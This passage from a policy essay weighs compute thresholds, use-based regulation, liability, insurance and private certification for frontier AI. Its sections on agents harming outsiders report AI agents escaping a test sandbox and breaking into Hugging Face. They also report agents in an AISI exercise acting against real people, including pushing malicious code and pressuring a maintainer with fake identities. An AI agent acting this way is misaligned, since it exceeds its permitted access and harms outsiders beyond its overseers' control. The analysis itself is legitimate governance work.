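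## Compute thresholds

A law that gives evaluators access to a developer's models, or makes the developer apply for a license, has to specify which developers it covers. Legislators don't want to include every student project, so most have set a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many opponents of licensing also object to compute thresholds, even when developers above the threshold only have to disclose information.

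### What a threshold counts

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters. This gives a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

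Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold.

If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in 29 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. The table applies the same illustrative assumptions to models trained on 15 trillion tokens.

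| Parameters | Operations | Cost of the run | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1 million | No | No |
| 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁴ | $12.5 million | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | $150 million | Yes | Yes |

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give lower figures of $7 million and $70 million for the two thresholds. They assume slightly lower chip rental prices, and their totals imply that each chip does nearly twice as much useful work. Both their figures and those in the table exclude salaries and any computing beyond the final large run, so developing a frontier model costs much more than its last training run.

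### The lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer may try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because a great many people use it.

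President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used 10²⁶ again in SB 53, alongside its $500 million revenue cut-off.

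As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed 10²⁵, although estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. In 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. If they are right, a threshold that covered a handful of models in 2024 will cover much of the industry within a few years.

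### Regulating mathematics

The most sweeping objection is that a compute threshold regulates mathematics rather than conduct. Opponents argue that multiplying numbers harms nobody, and that Larkfield doesn't become careless when its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations.

Computation is harmless in itself, but a law can still use it to decide who should take precautions. Heim and Koessler point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators count users because a mistake by a large platform affects many people, not because each additional user does damage. Similarly, an AI law with a compute threshold regulates what a developer does once it has a large model, such as how it tests the model and protects it from theft.

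The objection is stronger if Larkfield needs a license to train the model at all, because then the law does forbid a calculation. But a libertarian who dislikes that rule would dislike it just as much if the threshold were based on employees or revenue, because the complaint is about requiring permission before anyone has done harm. If that complaint is right, it rules out preventive regulation in general, and changing the threshold won't answer it.

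### Cheaper computing and smaller companies

A more practical objection is that a fixed compute threshold covers smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of AI chip computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost $14 million in about seven years. Critics of California's SB 1047 made this objection in 2024, and legislators responded by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million to the bill.

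David Sacks, a venture investor who had advised President Trump on AI, revived the objection on October 17, 2026, the day after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ operations. Sacks granted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). When he returned to the subject on November 30, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports, he worried about the cost to small firms. The article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

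Sacks is right that the compute threshold no longer covers only giant companies. A well-funded startup can already afford a $14 million training run, and more startups will be able to each year. Whether the law would burden them depends on its other criteria. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described the company's proposal as a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers' models. If the law defines "large" by revenue, as California does, a startup can cross 10²⁵ without taking on the heaviest duties. Sacks's objection is therefore a reason to add a second condition, and it defeats only a law that relies on compute alone.

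### How well compute predicts danger

The remaining objection is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023. A year later, much smaller models were outperforming it, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute by the formula above.

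Such results are due partly to better algorithms and partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose Larkfield's 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of lessons. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so writing the lessons takes 8 × 10²³ operations. Larkfield then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the lessons. Even if regulators count both steps, the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold. The small model would usually be weaker than the large one, but it could still be more dangerous than regulators would expect from its own training compute.

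A model can also improve by doing more computing when someone uses it. Larkfield's 100-billion-parameter model might reason for a thousand tokens or a million before answering a question. Longer reasoning may solve a problem that shorter reasoning can't, but the training total is 9 × 10²⁴ operations in both cases. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made this method prominent. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

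Deciding what to include in the total has also become harder. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, usually added around 1 percent to the compute, and developers repeated them too often to keep measuring. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could have the same effect as multiplying the original compute by 5 to 20. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers thought that the later stages took 10 to 20 percent of all training compute. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the computing a model does if it continues learning after release. If states decide differently, one may cover a model that another exempts.

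The best recent evidence on the objection is a disclosure by Anthropic's McCandlish on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the totals include reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

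These totals are lower than an outsider would have predicted. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ in mid-2024 and reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the frontier would have reached between about 3 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The figure of 10²⁷ in the report on Sacks fits that trend and may be correct for other companies' largest models. McCandlish doesn't know his rivals' totals, though he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. But a threshold close to 10²⁷ would miss most Claude models.

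California's compute threshold may already have excluded an important incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ operations alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. A developer well placed to know has now said that the threshold is too high. It may not be the law's only gap, since the definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or injury.

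### A first filter

Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), who favor licensing, call a compute threshold "a first step" and describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy". They defend its use as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look from regulators. Tests of a model's abilities would then determine what precautions its developer must take. They think Hooker's critique overlooks this limited purpose.

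Compute has several advantages as a filter. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, so Larkfield would know months ahead that it needed better protection against theft. The calculation takes little work, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing Larkfield's data or code. The threshold is also hard for a developer to evade, because with the same algorithms, less compute generally produces a weaker model.

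The obvious alternative to compute thresholds is to cover models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who reject such thresholds, explain that this trigger would be hard to use because experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and because developers would have a reason not to look for abilities that would bring them under the law if found.

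Thresholds could also use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories pace their own progress with limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength, but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a compute measure misses. But it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do in practice.

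Whether compute is a good enough measure depends on what the law requires of a company that crosses the threshold. If it requires only a notice and some tests, a false alarm does little harm, so legislators can set the threshold low and catch most of the dangerous models. Under a licensing law, a false alarm could keep a harmless product off the market for months. Heim and Koessler accept that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. But a licensing law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would already have missed most of the year's Claude models, while a threshold of 10²⁵ would make many developers of harmless models wait for permission.

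The filter defense therefore justifies disclosure much better than it justifies licensing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, and refusing a license is clearly one. A licensing law could avoid the problem by using compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which need a license, though it would then depend on the quality of the tests.

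Changing the threshold can't satisfy all the critics. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a model of a given strength needs less compute every year. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more small companies can afford any given amount of compute. Heim and Koessler recognize both pressures and want regulators to update the threshold, as the EU's law allows. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves, set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But if somebody has completed a run of 10²⁷ operations, that threshold would now be 10²⁶ and would miss most of the Claude models.

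### Revenue and spending

A law can use compute to identify models and money to identify companies. The Great American AI Act draft took a similar approach. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, only developers with more than $500 million in revenue needed a safety framework, but frontier developers of any size had to publish a report with each new frontier model. The draft therefore still needed to define a frontier model.

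Revenue is easy to verify, and a company can't fall below a revenue threshold by improving its algorithms. But the threshold can miss AI companies that spend investors' money for years before selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. A revenue threshold could also cover a supermarket chain that earns billions but trains only low-risk models, such as one that predicts demand for milk.

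Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would base the threshold on AI research spending instead of compute. Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper that proposes this, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. As an illustration, they set the threshold at $1 billion a year in actual or planned spending on developing general-purpose AI. That would cover Safe Superintelligence if it spent its money quickly enough, and exempt the supermarket. They estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems.

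Their larger proposal, entity-based regulation, is to regulate the company rather than each model. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI company can likewise create danger without releasing a model, for example by letting a spy steal a powerful algorithm or by using a flawed model to build the next one.

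Regulating the company would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, Larkfield could call a major upgrade a minor revision and file nothing. An entity-based law might instead require it to report regularly on any dangerous abilities found in any of its models, including those it uses only internally.

A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. They also allow for a combined rule, under which training one model above 10²⁶ brings the whole company under the law. That would have helped with the Claude models, since one model above the threshold would have covered Anthropic.

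The trigger does not determine how strict the rules should be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from disclosure to the constant inspection and operating licenses that nuclear plants need. An opponent of licensing can therefore accept their trigger and still reject a license, but can no longer argue that the law must fail because nobody can define whom it covers.

### Cheap and dangerous models

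No threshold based on size can deal with a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Suppose the methods behind the most efficient Claude models leak, and a startup uses them to train a model that can attack hospital networks. The training run uses 10²⁵ operations and costs about $14 million. The startup has no revenue and spends far less than $1 billion on research. A compute threshold of 10²⁴ might cover the startup, but it would also cover many harmless developers, and regulators would need to lower it again after a few more years of better algorithms.

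On LessWrong, backslashN raised a similar problem with international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centers. Such agreements assume that nobody can build a dangerous model on smaller, unmonitored machines. That assumption may not hold for long if frontier models need less compute than people thought.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest dangers are likely to appear there first. But they acknowledge that for dangerous models behind the frontier, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict controls on who may possess or use such models might become necessary, but would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. Their most confident recommendation, which requires no threshold, is to spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly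 with the help of frontier models.

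## Regulating use instead of development, and developer liability

If no threshold can pick out every dangerous developer, legislators could leave developers alone and punish the people who misuse models, as Andreessen Horowitz wants. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a neighbor with a hammer, but legislators don't write special rules for making hammers. He argues that governments treated the internet the same way. They put no obligations on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but still held people responsible for breaking the law with a website or an email.

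Perault adds that laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. He would rather enforce those laws than write new ones for developers, though he accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information. He assumes that someone caused the harm deliberately, that the authorities can catch that person, and that fear of getting caught will deter enough others.

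The hammer analogy oversimplifies how the law has treated manufacturers. A hammer maker has legal duties, because a customer can sue if the head flies off a badly made hammer. Legislators also regulate how companies build products when accidents or misuse kill many people. American law punishes reckless drivers, but since the 1960s it has also set safety standards for the design of cars.

Email is a mixed example for Perault. The original protocol did not verify who sent a message, which made spam and forged messages easy to send. In 2003 Congress passed a law against deceptive bulk email, but the spam continued, and filters built by email companies did much more to keep it out of inboxes. The companies built those filters without being legally required to, which supports Perault, but punishing misuse achieved little by itself.

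### A user commits fraud

Suppose a swindler uses Larkfield's model to write to pensioners, pretending to be their bank. Fraud is already a crime, whatever tool the swindler uses. Licensing Larkfield would add little, because a model that can write honest letters for a bank can also write dishonest ones. Perault's argument is strongest in cases like this.

The case for regulating use instead of development weakens as the number of crimes grows. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents carrying out 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to respond to each one, while the developer might have no duty to prevent any of them. If the police can solve 50 cases a day and swindlers commit 500 frauds, each fraud has a 10 percent chance of being solved. At 10,000 frauds a day, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, and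 sentences would have to be 20 times as long to keep the expected punishment the same. The developer might stop many of the frauds by watching for suspicious accounts. Ball thinks it unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and the taxpayer.

A developer may also be the only company that can foresee a harm. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The shooter was plainly responsible for the killings, but the province claims that OpenAI had a separate duty to warn someone.

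Rules on use can also cost more than rules on development. Ball notes that many of them, such as a 2024 Colorado law and parts of the EU's AI Act, apply before any harm occurs by requiring businesses to assess the risks of certain AI systems they use. If 100,000 employers each spent $5,000 on paperwork, the total would be $500 million, compared with $20 million if ten developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance. Perault mainly wants the government to enforce existing laws after someone breaks them, which would avoid this cost. But legislators who are told to regulate use may well write something like Colorado's law.

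### A stranger modifies an open model

Suppose Larkfield publishes its model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. A criminal removes the safeguards, which Ball says often takes very little computing, and uses the model against a hospital. The law can punish the criminal if the police can find him and he lives in a country that will extradite him. Larkfield can't see what he is doing or take the model back.

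After Larkfield published the weights, only the criminal could have reduced the danger. A law that covers only use gives up the chance to require precautions before then. But developers may not have a reliable precaution to take. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in October 2026 that this was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but that further training by someone else might undo it. A law requiring safeguards that nobody could remove would in practice forbid companies from publishing weights.

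Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the danger they added, but warned that this could change with later models. The hammer analogy therefore works for an open model that is about as dangerous as other tools a criminal could get. It fails if tests before release show that the model is much more dangerous than those tools, because the developer then knows something about its product that no hammer maker has had to consider.

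### An agent harms outsiders during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack computer systems, with certain safeguards switched off. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models' actions "were unintended" and a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI said, according to the complaint, that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

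A similar incident at AISI came to light on July 28. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several companies' models, and in ten of those runs agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents caused real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off filters that customers' models normally have.

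No one intended to harm outsiders in either incident, so it is hard to say who counts as the user. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). On that view OpenAI was the user, and a law about use could hold it responsible. But OpenAI was using the model to develop it. If testing counts as use, a law regulating use can also cover how a laboratory tests its models, and Perault's distinction no longer protects development from regulation.

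AISI's incident also counts against a simple case for government control, because the careless tester was a government body. Its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and published what had happened. But they had judged open internet access safe for earlier models and did not reassess this soon enough as the models improved. A law that bound only developers would not have covered AISI.

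### Old laws and new agents

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach test Perault's claim that existing law is enough. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. The suit relies partly on California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer "knowingly" and without permission. The knowledge requirement is hard to meet when software did the hacking. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

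LASST also cites a California law that took effect in January 2026. Under the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), "it shall not be a defense" that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". This stops a developer from blaming the software, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of its case, including what OpenAI's staff knew.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on November 16 under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it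 had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

If Bonta wins, Perault will have been right that general laws can deal with new technology, because they will have applied to an incident that California's SB 53 did not cover. But the judge would then be deciding how OpenAI has to build and test its models, and Perault wants governments to stay out of such decisions. In September Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. Such an order would be more restrictive than most licensing proposals and would need no new law.

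### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbors

Under the negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. A person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* stands for the reduction.

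Suppose monitoring Larkfield's tests would cost $5 million and lower the chance of a $2 billion break-in from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The monitoring would prevent $10 million in expected harm, so Larkfield is careless if it skips the monitoring. If the monitoring cost $15 million, Larkfield could reasonably go without it, and victims of a break-in would get nothing from the company.

Under strict liability, Larkfield pays for the break-in either way. It would still buy the $5 million monitoring and refuse the $15 million version, because going without adds $10 million in expected damages. When courts get the calculation right, the two rules therefore lead to the same precautions and differ in who bears the remaining loss. But strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to work out what a careful AI laboratory would have done. It also gives Larkfield a reason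 to consider whether a risky experiment is worth running at all, which a negligence trial might never examine. American courts already apply strict liability to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

A safe harbor protects a company from certain lawsuits if it meets stated conditions. Legislators can attach one to either rule. For example, they might protect a developer from suits over its customers' crimes if the developer has passed an audit.

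### What SB 1047 would have imposed

California's SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers of frontier models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models from theft, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

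The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, but it was not a licensing law because it didn't require them to get an official's approval first.

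If a violation led to harm or an imminent danger, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, these limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill didn't create a new right for victims to sue. The penalties were small compared with the harms the bill addressed, and the power to sue a developer before a disaster may have mattered more.

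The dispute over open models was about who was responsible for a modified copy. Someone who spent more than $10 million on further training of another company's model could become the developer responsible for the modified copy. Below that figure, the original developer still had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified versions. If a gang spent $50,000 stripping the safeguards from Larkfield's published model, a court might have had to decide whether Larkfield should have published it. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, which is close to Perault's view.

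### Judges instead of regulators

Free-market thinkers disagree about liability. Some see courts as the proper alternative to agencies, because a judge normally has evidence of an actual harm and doesn't make everyone else wait for permission. In 1973 the libertarian legal scholar Richard Epstein defended strict liability on grounds of personal responsibility, arguing that a person who injures someone else should generally pay even if he was careful. But by 1985 he was criticizing how American courts had expanded product liability.

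Ball accepts that courts should handle most harms involving AI, because judges can adapt the law to cases that have happened. He objects to holding frontier developers liable when their customers misuse a model. His main argument is that AI will become a platform like electricity or the telephone network, and people swindled over the telephone can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether an owner who sells the water should be liable for everything people do with their intelligence for all time.

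The spring example shows that unlimited liability would be absurd, but a negligence rule doesn't impose unlimited liability. The owner would pay only if he had ignored a sensible precaution, such as refusing to sell to someone who had just announced a murder. The telephone comparison is flawed because Larkfield's model may write the swindler's script and Larkfield can watch for illegal requests, while a phone company only carries the call and generally may not listen to it. Ball himself says frontier developers should watch for such requests. He also acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Anyone who cites those industries to justify legal protection for AI developers can't easily leave out the regulation.

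Ball's practical objections are stronger. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another is more to blame. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries. Ball reports estimates that only about half the money paid out in such litigation reaches the victims, compared with 85 percent under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. A single bad ruling could also delay the American industry by much more than a month.

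Ball argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor customers and withdraw the model, so a company that publishes its weights will always seem to have done less than it could. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a court using Hand's formula could count what students and startups would lose if the weights stayed secret as part of the burden of the precaution. But jurors who have just heard from a hospital's patients may not count that loss for much, and a small developer that can't predict their decision may keep its model closed. Andreessen Horowitz also has an interest here, since it has invested in companies that publish their weights, including the French developer Mistral.

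### Weil's case and the insolvent company

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that liability could curb the worst dangers. He thinks developers take too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm from a disaster. A negligence rule won't correct this if nobody knows what precautions would make a model safe, because victims then can't show which precaution the developer failed to take. He therefore wants courts or legislators to treat the training and release of some advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable.

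But liability can't recover money that a company doesn't have. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is $100 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm. If a precaution would halve that chance, society should be willing to pay up to $1 billion for it, while the company would save only $50 million in expected liability. Strict liability doesn't help, because the company would still go bankrupt.

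The richest technology companies could pay $200 billion, but they couldn't cover the harm from a much larger disaster. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, its expected liability is $10 billion, while the expected harm is $160 billion. A rich company might also put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

Weil would collect the money earlier, by letting courts add punitive damages when a failure that could have caused a catastrophe causes only minor harm. The added damages would be for the risk the developer took. Suppose the $10 billion company also has a 20 percent chance of a small accident that would do $10 million in damage and have the same cause as the possible catastrophe. The company couldn't pay $190 billion of the catastrophe's cost, which at a 1 percent chance is $1.9 billion in expected harm. If the court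 would add $9.5 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company's expected payment would rise by 20 percent of that, which is also $1.9 billion. It would then face nearly the full expected cost of its risk while it still had the money to pay.

This solves the arithmetic, but it works only if a court can estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. To get punitive damages, a plaintiff would usually also have to show that the company had behaved recklessly or worse, unless a statute said otherwise. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and in the example they are 950 times as large.

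Some warnings never lead to a lawsuit. Nobody can recover much in damages for AISI's incident if the agents did no harm, even though the incident may reveal more about future dangers than an ordinary accident would. LASST had to tell the court that OpenAI's conduct had diverted LASST's staff and resources to responding to the breach.

### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. This may appeal to opponents of regulation, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect the laboratory and charge a careless developer more. In the example, if the 1 percent chance were annual, an insurer that covered the full $200 billion and judged the risk correctly would charge at least $2 billion a year. The developer would then have a reason to take precautions that it could otherwise ignore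 because its assets are limited.

But no insurer could pay $200 billion alone. The usual comparison is nuclear power. Under a 1957 law, American reactor owners must buy private coverage, now about $500 million per site, and after a larger accident they all contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability beyond that. The same amount for AI would cover 8 percent of the harm in the example. The government also licenses every reactor, so the nuclear industry has never relied on insurance in place of regulation.

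Insurance can also become unaffordable or unavailable. Ball points to the 1980s, when vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care centers and towns struggled to get coverage because nobody could predict what courts would award. Cessna stopped making its small piston-engine airplanes in 1986, blaming liability, and started again after Congress in 1994 limited lawsuits over older aircraft. Demand had also fallen for other reasons, but the episode shows that lawsuits can help take a legal product off the market without a regulator refusing approval. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims.

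Mandatory insurance also comes close to licensing. If the law forbids Larkfield to release a model without coverage and every insurer refuses to cover the company, Larkfield can't release the model. Larkfield still needs somebody's permission, though a libertarian may prefer to have several insurers make that decision rather than one agency, because insurers compete and lose money by refusing good customers.

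### Competing certifiers

Ball's own proposal, from April 2025, gives developers legal protection in exchange for private oversight. A government commission would license several private organizations to write safety standards and audit AI companies once a year. A developer could choose which organization certified it, and victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. A developer without certification could still release its models, but victims could sue it for such harm.

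The certifiers would compete on price and method, and Ball expects some to use AI to conduct audits. If the commission found that a certifier had been negligent, it could revoke the certifier's license, and every developer the certifier had approved would lose its protection. Ball intends this to give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

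Under Ball's plan, unlike under a licensing agency, no official approves a model and a company can refuse to take part, which matters to libertarians. The licensed auditors in the 2026 federal bills would do similar work, but the largest developers would have to hire one. The plan also avoids giving one regulator a monopoly, which Ball thinks would attract lobbying from doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professions that AI might replace.

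The penalty for lax certification may be too severe to use. If one certifier had approved half the industry, revoking its license would expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure not to do it. If certifiers don't believe they could lose their licenses, they might become like the rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis and were paid by the banks selling them.

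The offer may also be worth too little to developers. The company in the insolvency example has expected liability of $100 million, so even complete legal protection is worth only about that much to it. It would turn down any certification that cost more, although the expected harm is $2 billion. If courts decide that developers don't have to pay for their customers' crimes, the protection is worth almost nothing. And when a certified developer's model helps a criminal, the victims lose the right to sue the only party likely to have money. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller disasters, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. That would help the victims of larger disasters but make certification less attractive.

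Ball's plan deals better with an agent that escapes a test. Although he is a critic of developer liability, he would leave developers fully liable for harm from their own use of a model, whether or not they had a certificate. If an OpenAI model got out of its secure test environment and started defrauding people, he wrote, the company "could and likely should" face liability under existing law. Fifteen months later, in a case of this kind, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

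### Whether the industry contradicts itself

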